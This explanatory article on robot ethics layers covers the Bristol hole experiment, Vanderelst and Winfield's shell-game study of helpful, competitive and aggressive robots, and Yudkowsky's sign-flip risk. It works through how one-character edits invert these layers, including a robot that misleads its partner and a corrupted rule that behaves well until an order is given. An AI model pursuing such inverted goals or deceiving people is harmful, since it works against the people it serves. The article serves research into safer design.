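# How Easily Ethical Robot Controllers Can Be Inverted into Harmful Ones

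## What is an ethics layer in a robot?

An ethics layer is a separate part of a robot's controller, the software that turns sensor readings into movement. It checks the robot's possible actions against ethical rules and can block an action or impose one. The idea comes from machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that consider people's interests when they act.

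Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, roboticists at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, built such a layer and also raised a serious objection to it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they changed a single line of a helpful robot's code and made it compete with or mislead its partner in a simple guessing game. How worrying that result is depends on how these layers work and what the changed line was part of.

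### Which machines count as ethical

The Dartmouth philosopher James Moor proposed a classification in 2006 that most of the field still starts from, and he explained it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). It runs from the weakest sense of "ethical" to the strongest:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation does people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
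- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty in its design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount.
- An *explicit ethical agent* holds general ethical principles and applies them to the situation at hand. Moor points to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act: protect humans, obey them, and preserve yourself, in that order of priority.
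- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor says an explicitly ethical machine acts *from* ethics, whereas an implicitly ethical one, such as a cash machine, merely acts *according to* ethics. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he conceded that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), complained that the scheme never defines a moral agent and gives engineers no technical distinctions to work with. They offered a more usable definition, under which a machine is explicitly ethical if one can find normative premises directly in its program or reasoning. By that test, they counted 48 such machines in the research literature, some of them only designs.

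The dispute over inversion concerns explicit ethical agents because their ethical premises can be located. A cash machine's honesty is spread throughout its design, so nobody can point to the line that makes it honest. An explicit ethical agent, however, has its rules in one place, next to software that predicts what will hurt people. Implicit agents can also be corrupted. Moor gives the example of the spam zombie, a home computer that a virus has reconfigured to send junk mail. The dispute is about whether explicit rules make the corruption easier, or its results worse.

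### How the layer works

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, give a full description of the design. They begin with an ordinary controller that has three levels. The top level sets long-term goals, such as delivering a parcel to a certain room. The middle level breaks a goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the bottom level turns tasks into motor movements. The ethics layer is a fourth level that can examine proposals from any of the others. It runs in a loop:

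1. The controller proposes a small set of actions. In the 2017 experiments, which used Nao humanoid robots, these were two target positions in the arena and up to three points along the path that the person seemed to be taking.
2. A simulation predicts where each action would leave the robot and the person. It needs a model of the robot, a model of the surroundings and a model of the person.
3. An evaluation turns the predictions for each action into one number, the *desirability value*, and ranks the actions by it.
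4. The layer blocks actions or imposes the best one, or it leaves the controller alone.

On the Nao robots, the whole loop took about a second. A second robot, the *proxy human*, played the person, and the model of that person consisted of only four assumptions: she walks straight to her goal, she is safer the further she stays from the dangerous spot, she stops if the robot comes within half a metre, and she prefers the robot to follow her orders. Vanderelst and Winfield think a model needs only as much detail as the robot's job requires, though they also say it may be the hardest part of the layer to build.

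The simulation only predicts outcomes, and the ethics enters when the robot evaluates them. Vanderelst and Winfield state that the method for combining several predictions into one number determines which ethical rules the robot implements. Following Asimov, their 2017 formula ranked the person's safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's safety.

A robot's designers could spread the ethics through the controller's existing levels instead of adding a separate layer. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that human brains most likely make ethical decisions with the same machinery as other decisions. But they prefer a separate layer for two reasons, and credit both to Ronald Arkin, who had proposed an "ethical governor" of this kind for military robots. A separate layer can serve as a fail-safe, because it checks behaviour just before the robot carries it out. Engineers can also inspect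 it without understanding everything else in the controller.

There is some evidence for the second advantage. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote an early ethics layer as a stand-alone program and tested it with a model checker, a tool that checks every possible execution of a program. Their test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans who might walk into it. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the human. They did prove that a human does not fall in whenever the robot registers that this human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. This is a much stronger assurance than a series of successful trials gives, but it holds for a simplified reimplementation and not for the code that had driven the physical robots.

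Layers differ in how much power they have over the robot. A *veto filter* can forbid proposed actions but cannot propose or impose any. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that most of the systems they surveyed only vetoed or ranked what the underlying controller suggested, though several of the systems' designers saw a need for layers that could start a different course of action. In practice, the distinction between vetoing and imposing actions is not sharp. If the controller proposes every point the robot could move to, a layer that forbids all but one in effect orders the robot to move to that point. Vanderelst and Winfield describe their layer as able to prevent an action or enforce it.

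Researchers are still extending the design. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds an ethics module with its own reasoning unit to an agent that learns from rewards. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter between a controller and its motors that makes the smallest correction needed to bring an action back towards a set of norms. They name Arkin's governor and Winfield's simulation-based layer as its closest predecessors.

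### The hole experiment

Winfield, Blum and Liu ran the first robot test of the Bristol design in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). They gave a small wheeled robot a *consequence engine*, their name for an internal simulation that a robot uses to predict how each possible action would affect itself and others. They introduce it with a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four options, and each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

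| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

The robot picks among these using an if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot goes ahead right. It does so despite the collision, which it would normally avoid, because the person would otherwise fall into the hole.

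For the physical version, the researchers placed a virtual hole, 60 cm square, in an arena a little over two metres long. An overhead tracking system gave the robot its own position and that of the proxy human, a second robot that could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. Every half second, the consequence engine, which ran on a nearby laptop, simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead. The robot could not push or warn the proxy human, so it could intervene only by getting in the way, which triggered the other robot's obstacle avoidance and turned it aside.

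In every run with no other robot in the arena, the robot steered around the hole to its goal. In every run with one proxy human, it left its route, headed the proxy human off and then went on to its goal. The conditions were favorable, since the experimenters had told the robot where the hole was and the proxy human moved much as the simulation assumed it would.

The robot did not literally run the if-then rule. As Dennis and colleagues explain, the working version gave each action a weighted sum of several scores: how close the action brought the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a human, and how close it brought the robot to the humans. The action with the highest total won. Numbers of this sort are *goal weights*, which set how much each party's outcome counts in the desirability value. With just a human and a robot to consider, the sum has the form

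$$q = w_h\,q_h + w_r\,q_r$$

where $q_h$ and $q_r$ say how good the predicted outcome is for the human and for the robot, and $w_h$ and $w_r$ are the weights. A large enough $w_h$ makes the robot behave as if it had a rule that humans come first, and Winfield's team chose their weights to get that behaviour.

### Failure and inversion

Then the team added a second proxy human, and the results got worse. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and headed for it together. Winfield gave the full count on his blog in August 2014:

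| Proxy humans rescued | Runs (of 33) |
| --- | --- |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot saved at least one proxy human in about 58% of runs and none in the rest, although by Winfield's account there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed that it failed because it would start towards one proxy human, then turn around when the simulation flagged the other. Winfield called this dithering. The consequence engine started afresh every half second with no record of its previous choice, so the robot could abandon a rescue it had begun. When it did succeed, chance differences in timing had usually broken the tie.

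Winfield and colleagues could easily have written a tie-breaking rule, but they left it out on purpose because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves first. In a later talk, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) also considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, and judged this "just as bad". That seems too harsh if one only counts rescues, because a robot that kept to its first choice would probably have saved someone in many of those 14 runs. However, it could not have corrected a first choice that turned out to be wrong.

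An intact layer can also fail by misjudging actions, not just by dithering. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a layer for a robot arm, tested in simulation. Instead of a consequence engine, it has a small language model that reads a description of the task and estimates how likely the action is to be unethical. If the risk score is too high, the arm moves to a safe pose. The language model classified about 73% of its test descriptions correctly, but it accepted 419 of the 1,285 it should have flagged, or about one in three. It had learned its training examples too closely and did poorly on new ones.

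All of these are ordinary engineering failures, in which the layer was designed to pursue the right outcome but didn't achieve it. *Inversion* is a change that makes a controller pursue the outcomes its engineers built it to prevent, while leaving its other abilities intact. The dithering robot let proxy humans fall into the hole, but at every half-second step it still assigned higher desirability values to a rescue, whereas an inverted version would assign higher values to the fall.

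Faster simulation, more accurate tracking and a memory of past choices would have helped Winfield's robot rescue more proxy humans. The same improvements would make an inverted robot more harmful, because it could better predict which of its actions would lead to a proxy human falling into the hole.

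## How did one changed line turn a helpful robot into a harmful one?

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote two harmful versions of the line they changed. One made the robot take the prize in the guessing game for itself, and the other made it steer its partner into losing.

In a blog post about his paper with Vanderelst, Winfield traces the experiment to a 2014 radio interview, in which a BBC presenter asked him whether someone who can make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. He knew the answer was yes, but not how easy it would be. Vanderelst devised the test. The two released a preprint in 2016 and presented a peer-reviewed version at a conference on AI, ethics and society in February 2018. Both versions have the same experiment and equations, but in the later one they are much more doubtful about building ethical robots at all.

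### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles them and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robot assistant called Walter, which has X-ray vision. Walter points out the right cup and stops the player when she is about to pick a wrong one. Besides X-ray vision, Walter needs the ability to predict that pointing at a cup will lead her to choose it, and some model of her preferences, for example that she would rather win money than lose it.

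The laboratory version used two Nao robots, each 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 m. One was the assistant, which had an ethics layer, and the other was the proxy human, which had none. Two large buttons marked on the floor, left and right, replaced the cups, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The correct button counted as a reward for whichever robot pressed it, and the wrong one as a penalty. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets and reported the robots' positions 30 times a second.

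In place of X-ray vision, the experimenters told the assistant at the start of each trial which button was correct. They also chose which button the proxy human would head for, so that they could test a good guess and a bad one separately. The experiment therefore did not test how a robot would find out what is good for a person, which is a large part of the problem in most real jobs.

The assistant also began each trial without a destination, unlike the robot in the hole experiment, and stood still until its ethics layer gave it something to do. The layer therefore selected all of the assistant's actions rather than supervising another controller.

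### Five actions and their predicted outcomes

The assistant could do one of five things:

- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
- stay where it was and point to the left button
- stay where it was and point to the right button

About once a second, the layer predicted how each of these would turn out. Vanderelst and Winfield describe a simple simulation for this, which works as follows:

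1. It guesses where the proxy human is going. It compares the proxy's direction of movement with the direction to each button, and takes the button with the smaller angle as the goal.
2. It extends the paths of both robots, using their estimated speeds.
3. If the paths would bring the two robots within 0.5 m of each other, it assumes that both stop there, since both run an obstacle-avoidance program. Otherwise each robot ends up at its destination.
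4. If the action is pointing, it assumes that the proxy human believes the gesture, drops its current goal and walks to the indicated button.

The result for each action is a final position for the proxy human and another for the assistant. The rest of the process depends on these two positions.

The last assumption is open to some doubt. The experimenters had programmed the proxy human to keep to its first choice unless the assistant pointed to the other button or blocked the way. This prediction could not fail, because the proxy was built to obey just as the simulation assumed. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether they would follow a robot's gesture so readily.

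This matters for the helpful version of the robot too, because the layer keeps no record of whether its last gesture worked. If the proxy human had ignored the pointing, the simulation would have predicted every second that pointing was about to succeed. The robot could have stepped in the way, but under the published rules it would probably have kept pointing while the proxy human walked onto the wrong button.

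The assistant had plenty of time for its calculations if the robots walked at speeds similar to those in a companion experiment. The shell-game papers do not give speeds, but Vanderelst and Winfield reported them for their work on Asimov's laws, which used the same type of robot and an arena of the same size. There they slowed the proxy human to no more than about 3 cm a second so that the robot with the ethics layer, which walked at up to 8 cm a second, could intercept it. At 3 cm a second, a walk of 1.5 m takes 50 seconds, which would let the layer repeat its calculations about 50 times.

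### The formula and the line that changed

The layer scores each final position by its distance from the wrong button. If $d$ is that distance in metres, the score is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1. The score is 0.076 on the wrong button ($d = 0$), 0.5 at a quarter of a metre and 0.924 at half a metre. At 1 m it is 0.999, so any further distance adds almost nothing. The curve works much like a switch between "on or near the wrong button" and "safely away from it".

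The layer calculates this score twice for every action, once from the proxy human's final position and once from the assistant's own. Call the results $q_h$ and $q_r$. A single line of code then turns them into the desirability value $q$. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line:

| Robot | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Ethical | $q = q_h$ |
| Competitive ("egoistic" in the 2016 version) | $q = q_r$ |
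| Aggressive | $q = -q_h$ |

In the goal weights from the previous section, the ethical robot has a weight of 1 on the human's outcome and 0 on its own. The competitive robot swaps these weights. The aggressive robot has a weight of −1 on the human's outcome and 0 on its own, so it differs from the ethical robot by one minus sign.

After ranking the actions, the layer subtracts the lowest value from the highest. If the difference is more than 0.2, it imposes the highest-valued action. All three robots used the same list of actions, simulation, sigmoid and threshold.

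Each of the three rules uses only one party's score, which always rises with that party's distance from the wrong button. So the ethical robot picks the action that leaves the proxy human furthest from the wrong button, and the aggressive robot picks the one that leaves the proxy human nearest. The competitive robot picks the action that leaves itself furthest from the wrong button. The exact shape of the sigmoid affects only the 0.2 test.

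The numbers 10 and 0.25 are arbitrary. Vanderelst and Winfield said so when they used the same values in their Asimov experiments, and they reported that other values gave qualitatively similar results. In the shell game, changing these numbers could not change the order of the five actions, as long as the curve still rises.

### What the three robots did

The experimenters ran each robot in two situations, with the proxy human starting towards the correct button or towards the wrong one. The labels on their plots give the outcomes:

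| Robot | Proxy human starts towards the correct button | Proxy human starts towards the wrong button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | Assistant does nothing. Proxy reaches the correct button. | Assistant points to the correct button. Proxy switches and reaches it. |
| Competitive | Assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the proxy. | Assistant walks to the correct button. Proxy carries on to the wrong one. |
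| Aggressive | Assistant points to the wrong button. Proxy switches and ends up there. | Assistant does nothing. Proxy ends up at the wrong button. |

The competitive robot does the same thing in both columns because the proxy human's movements don't affect its choice. It blocks the proxy human only because both happen to be walking to the same place. The aggressive robot does the opposite of what the ethical robot does, but it has to watch the proxy human just as closely to know when to interfere and when not to.

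A single trial would not always show whether the assistant was ethical or aggressive. If it stands still while its partner walks to a button, it could be an ethical robot whose partner has guessed correctly or an aggressive one whose partner has guessed wrong, and an observer would have to know the correct button to tell which.

When the partner heads for the wrong button, the labelled plot in the Vanderelst and Winfield paper shows the competitive robot going to the correct one. The formula gives the same result, since the wrong button is the worst place the competitive robot could go. Winfield's wording in his blog account of the experiment can suggest instead that the robot follows its partner to the wrong button.

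The plots show three runs for each of the six combinations, 18 in total. The papers do not report how many trials the experimenters ran overall, or whether any went wrong. Three runs are enough to show that changing the line can have this effect, which is the paper's main claim, but measuring how reliably it does would take a longer series, like the 33 runs of the hole experiment.

The robots' names also somewhat overstate what they did. The aggressive robot only raised an arm and pointed, and the "penalty" was a label the experimenters had assigned to a patch of floor. "Deceptive" would describe the behaviour better, although Vanderelst and Winfield call it aggressive because it aims to make the partner lose and brings the robot no gain.

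### One decision, worked through

This example works through the arithmetic for one moment in one trial, when the proxy human is heading for the wrong button. Neither version of the paper gives the distance between the buttons, so the example assumes 1.5 m, which would fit on the published plots. It also assumes that the assistant is waiting 1 m from each button, that it can reach either one well before the proxy human, and that the two robots' paths come close only if both go to the same button. The distances and scores below are therefore illustrative.

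The second and third columns give the predicted final distance from the wrong button. The last three give the desirability value under each rule, with the highest in bold.

| Assistant's action | Proxy human | Assistant | Ethical ($q_h$) | Competitive ($q_r$) | Aggressive ($-q_h$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 m | 1 m | 0.076 | 0.999 | **−0.076** |
| Walk to wrong button | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.924 | 0.076 | −0.924 |
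| Walk to correct button | 0 m | 1.5 m | 0.076 | **1.000** | **−0.076** |
| Point to wrong button | 0 m | 1 m | 0.076 | 0.999 | **−0.076** |
| Point to correct button | 1.5 m | 1 m | **1.000** | 0.999 | −1.000 |

In the second row, the assistant reaches the wrong button before the proxy human and stands on it. The proxy human's obstacle avoidance then makes it stop half a metre short. The ethical robot rates this outcome highly, at 0.924, even though the proxy human has not pressed the correct button and has won nothing. Pointing to the correct button scores only slightly higher, at 1.000. If the assistant had been unable to point, the ethical version would have blocked the proxy human.

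The formula therefore rewards the partner's distance from the wrong button, not winning. This works well enough in the ethical case because the correct button is the farthest the assistant can send its partner from the wrong one.

The competitive robot tries to win only in some layouts, since nothing in the code gives it credit for pressing the correct button. Here, walking to the correct button has the highest value only because that button is 1.5 m from the wrong one and the robot's waiting place is only 1 m from the wrong one. Before rounding, the difference in value between walking there and doing nothing is about 0.0006. If the robot had been waiting 2 m from the wrong button, doing nothing would have had the highest value, and the robot would have stood still and given up the prize. When its waiting place is equally far from both buttons, it tries to win only if the buttons are further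 from each other than from the robot.

This casts more doubt on the label than on the result. The changed line did make the assistant stop helping, and in the experimenters' layout it also took the reward. But making a robot compete in any layout would require writing a score for winning, which is slightly more than swapping one variable for another.

### Ties

In the aggressive column, three actions tie for the highest value. If the proxy human is already on its way to the wrong button, it will get there whether the assistant does nothing, walks to the correct button or points to the wrong one. The tie is exact because the simulation puts the proxy human at the same spot in all three cases. Under the rule, the layer must impose the action with the highest value, but here three actions share that value.

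In the published runs, the assistant did nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield explain that the aggressive robot never goes to the correct button because its own gain doesn't motivate it. But by their formula, it has no reason to avoid that button either. Something else in the program must have determined what it did, and they do not say what. One plausible guess is the order in which the actions were listed, since many standard routines for finding a maximum return the first of several equal entries, and the paper's description of the five actions starts with doing nothing.

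The proxy human loses in all three cases, so the robot is harmful however the tie is broken, and the tie-break changes only how the harm looks from outside. With a different tie-break, the same line of code would have produced a robot that pointed its partner towards a button the partner was already approaching, or one that walked off and collected the reward while its partner lost.

The ethical robot also has a tie when the proxy human starts towards the *correct* button. With the same assumed distances, the proxy human ends up 1.5 m from the wrong button whether the assistant does nothing, points to the correct button or walks to the wrong one. All three actions have a value of 1.000. The published ethical robot did nothing here, as most people would want, but the formula alone does not require it.

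Walking to the correct button has almost the same value in that situation. The assistant would get there first and its partner would stop half a metre away, at least 1 m from the wrong button, for a value of 0.999 or more. Under the ethical formula, taking the prize before the partner can reach it is therefore about as good as letting the partner win. Similarly, the aggressive formula hardly counts it as a loss when the partner is blocked. Only pointing to the wrong button gets a markedly different value, −0.076 for the aggressive robot against roughly −1 for everything else. This is the clearest decision in the experiment, and the one in which the robot actively misleads its partner.

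### The 0.2 threshold

The threshold is supposed to keep the layer from interfering when the choice makes little difference. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), the preprint of Vanderelst and Winfield's Asimov work, gives an example. When the proxy human had ordered the robot to walk to a dangerous spot, the formula left out the robot's own safety, and all possible actions scored the same. The difference between the highest and lowest scores was zero, so the layer let the robot carry out the order.

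In the shell game, the threshold cannot have this effect on the ethical or the aggressive robot. The five actions always include pointing to the correct button and pointing to the wrong one, and the simulation always assumes that the proxy human obeys. One of these actions gives a $q_h$ of about 1 and the other 0.076. The difference is therefore about 0.92 in every cycle of every trial, so the layer always imposes an action, even if that action is to do nothing.

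In the published version of the Asimov work, Vanderelst and Winfield instead compare the best action with the *next best* and impose it only if it is at least 0.2 better, to avoid needless switching when the values are noisy. Both versions of the shell-game paper keep the comparison of the highest value with the lowest.

In the worked example, the choice of test determines whether the robots act. The ethical robot's best action beats its second best by 0.076, the competitive robot's by about 0.0006, and the aggressive robot's two best actions tie. With the next-best test, none of the three layers would impose an action at that moment. The ethical assistant would start to point only once its partner was too close to the wrong button to be blocked. The competitive assistant would stay in place unless it was waiting within about 39 cm of the wrong button. The real competitive robot walked to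 the correct button, so the experimenters presumably used the test they printed.

The text leaves out the tie-break and the button spacing, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment would need the code. The 2016 preprint has a section on data and code, but it has a row of X's where the address should be, and the conference version omits the section.

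## Why does so small a change suffice?

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising" because they think helping and harming draw on the same abilities. Walter can predict a player's choices and has a model of what she wants. A robot meant to make her lose would need both just as much, and would differ from Walter only in how it ranked the outcomes.

They also warn that the better a robot understands people, the more harm a corrupted version could do. To help people in real jobs, a robot will need some understanding of their weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions. One extension that Vanderelst and Winfield proposed for their ethics layer illustrates the risk. If no available action scores well enough, the evaluation step sends its results back to the step that generates actions, which then looks for better ones. For example, a robot whose simulation shows that opening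 a door would hit someone might then consider warning her first. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2018 that researchers in Bristol were working on a layer that could request further options in this way. If the ranking were reversed, the same loop would search for more harmful actions.

The argument fits some harms better than others. A robot can roll over a person's foot without an ethics layer or any idea of what she wants, but to mislead her, it must predict what she will believe and what she will do about it.

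Even in the shell game, the helpful and harmful robots need slightly different sets of actions. The ethical robot never points to the wrong button, because no action has a lower value under its rule. If the programmers had left that action off the list, the aggressive robot could still have stood by while its partner made a mistake, but it could not have turned a correct guess into a wrong one. When its partner was heading for the correct button, the four remaining actions would have differed in value by less than 0.001, too little for the layer to impose any of them.

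However, the robot's options are pointing left and pointing right, and which one is wrong changes from trial to trial, so excluding the wrong one takes an extra rule outside the evaluation step. An attacker would then have to change two places in the code instead of one, which is a modest improvement.

### How far the weights can drift

Each of the three shell-game robots weights only one party's outcome in the sum $q = w_h q_h + w_r q_r$. Most practical robots would need to give some weight to both, if only to avoid breaking themselves. How far can $w_h$, the weight on the human's outcome, fall before such a robot stops helping?

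Take the moment from the worked table, when the proxy human is heading for the wrong button. The robot can help by pointing to the correct button or serve itself by walking there. Compared with walking, pointing raises the human's score by 0.924 and lowers the robot's own by about 0.00055. The robot therefore points as long as

$$\frac{w_h}{w_r} > \frac{0.00055}{0.924} \approx 0.0006$$

The robot would still help even if its own outcome counted a thousand times as much as its partner's. But this is weak evidence about its ethics, since helping barely worsens its own outcome here. If it were waiting 0.25 m from the wrong button, its own score there would be only 0.5, and it would help only if its partner's outcome counted more than 0.54 times as much as its own.

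Helping also endangered the robot in the hole experiment. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes the robot as choosing the action with the lowest combined danger, which amounts to weighting the robot's danger and the person's equally. Bumping into the person has a total danger of 8 (4 for the robot and 4 for her), and standing still while she falls in has a total of 10 (0 for the robot and 10 for her). The rescue adds 4 points of danger for the robot and removes 6 for the person, so it remains the better action only while $w_h/w_r$ is above two thirds.

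The shell game looks less robust when the partner has guessed correctly and is already walking to the correct button. All the robot has to do then is stay out of the way. But as the previous section showed, the formula hardly counts it as a loss if the partner is blocked. If the partner approaches along the line between the buttons and stops 1 m from the wrong one, being blocked costs it 0.00055, exactly what the robot gains by taking the button. The robot leaves its partner alone only if $w_h$ is greater than $w_r$, and for other approaches the boundary is higher still. With the assumed distances and a positive $w_r$, the robot's behaviour changes as follows:

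| $w_h/w_r$ | Partner heading for the wrong button | Partner heading for the correct button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 (or higher) | Robot points to the correct button | Robot does not interfere |
| 0.0006 to 1 | Robot points to the correct button | Robot takes the button first |
| −0.0006 to 0.0006 | Robot takes the correct button, partner loses | Robot takes the button first |
| Below −0.0006 | Robot takes the correct button, partner loses | Robot points to the wrong button |

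Other things being equal, the robot prefers its partner to lose as soon as $w_h$ drops below zero. The weight must be slightly more negative before this preference outweighs the reward the robot would get for taking the button itself.

A drifting weight is therefore quite a different fault from a changed sign. As the weight falls, the robot becomes selfish before it becomes malicious, so its owner has some chance of noticing. If the robot's own outcome has no weight, as in the published ethical version, the robot doesn't go through a selfish stage. Instead, while $w_h$ is between about −0.22 and 0.22, the 0.2 threshold keeps the layer from imposing anything, and the assistant just stands there. Outside that range, only the sign of the weight affects the ranking.

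Changing the weight from 1 to −1 skips all these intermediate stages. The edit adds only one character to the program, but it is a large change in the weight, from full concern for the human to the exact opposite.

### Would a different design be harder to invert?

The shell-game layer is easy to invert because everything passes through a single number. Other designs have more structure, and the effect of a small edit on each of them is worth checking.

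For their work on Asimov's laws, Vanderelst and Winfield used a formula with built-in priorities. It combines predictions of the human's safety, the robot's own safety, and whether the robot obeys an order. Both safety scores use the same sigmoid as in the shell game, on which a score of 0.75 corresponds to about 36 cm from the dangerous spot. If the human's score is above 0.75, the value of an action is the robot's own safety score plus a bonus for carrying out an order or minus a penalty for ignoring one. Otherwise, only the human's safety counts. Changing the sign of the obedience term would make this robot defy harmless orders, but would not change the rule for people in danger.

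The 2016 preprint of the same work has a simpler rule, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If nobody has given an order and the human's score is above 0.75, the robot adds its own score to the human's. Otherwise, it uses the human's score alone. Without an order, every action that keeps the human out of danger has a value above 0.82, and every action that doesn't has at most 0.75. Three one-character edits to this rule have three different effects:

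- A minus sign in front of the whole value inverts the robot completely. It prefers outcomes in which the human comes to harm, and if no available action can harm her, it walks into danger itself.
- Changing "above 0.75" to "below 0.75" removes the priority. Letting the human walk into danger while the robot stays well clear now has a value of about 1.08, and stopping her safely has at most 1.
- A minus sign in the "otherwise" part alone does nothing at first. Without an order, safe actions are still worth more than 0.82 and dangerous ones are now worth less than zero, so the robot goes on protecting people whenever it can. Once somebody gives it an order, however, the "otherwise" part applies to every action, and the robot ranks them by how badly the human fares.

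The extra structure protects against some edits, but it also lets a corrupted robot behave perfectly until a particular condition occurs.

Ranked logical rules use no weights. In the version that Dennis and colleagues wrote for their model checker, the layer has a list of parties in order of priority and a table of how severe each outcome is. It keeps only the actions with the least severe outcomes for the first party on the list, then applies the same test to the remaining actions for the next party. As long as the list stays the same, numerical drift cannot make the robot's interests outweigh a person's.

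Swapping two entries in the list is enough to make the robot selfish. In the four-action example with the hole, a robot that puts itself first either stands still or goes ahead left, and the person falls in. Reversing the comparison, so that the layer keeps the *most* severe outcomes, makes the robot destroy itself along with the person it was supposed to protect, which the aggressive shell-game robot would not do. Three of the four actions send the person into the hole, and the same comparison, then applied to the robot, selects the one that sends the robot in too.

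Ranked rules are easier to check than weighted sums, even if they are no harder to invert. Dennis and colleagues gave the layer four abstract actions and had the model checker try every combination of four possible outcomes for each. They proved that the layer selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action would too. An inverted copy would fail that test if someone reran it after the change. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar property, "least worst", as something engineers can verify in any ethical theory that orders options. The paper's governor compares the robot's tasks using Asimov's laws and marks which is preferable to which. A program that read those marks backwards would pick the worst task.

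GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, is an intermediate case. It learns from professional ethicists how to choose between two actions. According to Dennis and Fisher, it scores both actions on features such as privacy or patient safety and subtracts one set of scores from the other. The learned principle uses inequalities to divide the possible combinations of differences into regions, each with a preferred action. A wrong sign in one inequality would typically corrupt the choice in some regions but not others. Reversing the final preference would invert every choice, as in the shell game.

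A veto filter is the most resistant of these designs because it has no ranking to reverse. If someone negates its yes-or-no test, it passes only what it used to forbid, so it can cause harm only if the controller proposes something harmful. A delivery robot whose controller proposes only ordinary routes would stop moving, because the negated filter would reject them all, and its owner would notice within minutes. Deleting the filter is harder to notice than negating it, because the robot carries on normally until its controller proposes something dangerous.

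This protection depends on the controller. If the controller proposes every position the robot could reach, as in the hole experiment, a negated filter leaves all the harmful options and no others. Even then, the filter doesn't rank those options by harm, so the controller chooses among them by its own criteria, such as the distance to its goal.

Veto filters are the hardest design to turn into a harmful robot, but they also do the least good. The Bristol robots were built to go and save someone even when the controller hasn't proposed it, and a veto filter can't do that.

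### Is a perfect system one sign away from the worst one?

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, raises a more drastic version of the same worry. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, imagines an artificial general intelligence that contains an exact description of human values, a function $V$. A system that maximises $V$ is close in design to one that maximises $-V$. But a system that maximised $-V$ would seek out whatever people value least, which might be worse than everyone's quick death. Yudkowsky calls this a hyperexistential risk and argues that designers should stay far away from any system that could produce it.

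The full text on Arbital, a website for explanations of technical subjects, considers a patch in which the designers add a second term, so that $U = V + W$, where $W$ makes writing a certain meaningless string on paper the worst possible event. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of $U$, the system would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of torturing anyone. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the AGI could work out that the horrible event is likely only because $W$ refers to it, and it would drop $W$ when designing its successor. More simply, the patch gives no protection if the error flips the sign of $V$ alone, because the system then maximises $-V + W$.

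He prefers to leave the information out. An early AGI should do limited tasks, avoid side effects its operators haven't approved, and never hold a complete description of human values, particularly of anything worse than death. If its designers label death and all worse fates alike as "bad", reversing the sign will not make the AGI favor the worst of them.

The shell game illustrates this. The aggressive robot tried to do the most harm its formula could express, which was getting another robot to stand on the wrong patch of floor. The formula contained nothing about pain or injury, so reversing it could not produce a robot that sought to cause them. An ethics layer with a detailed model of a person's fears would be much more dangerous with the sign changed.

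Leaving information out has a drawback, as readers of the Arbital page pointed out. A system that rates death and worse fates equally has no basis for choosing death over something worse when those are the only options left. Another reader doubted that the separation is possible, since people's values are mostly comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, a system has to learn that she dislikes pain. This objection seems right for a system that learns values in general, but it is harder to apply to a narrow one like the shell-game layer.

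Yudkowsky accepts that being close to a bad design is not always alarming. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, and people just try to prevent the error. He thinks this approach must suffice for ordinary catastrophes, including human extinction, because any AGI powerful enough to prevent such a catastrophe is unavoidably close to an AGI that causes it. Outcomes worse than extinction are much narrower targets, so he considers it feasible and worthwhile to keep AGI designs away from them.

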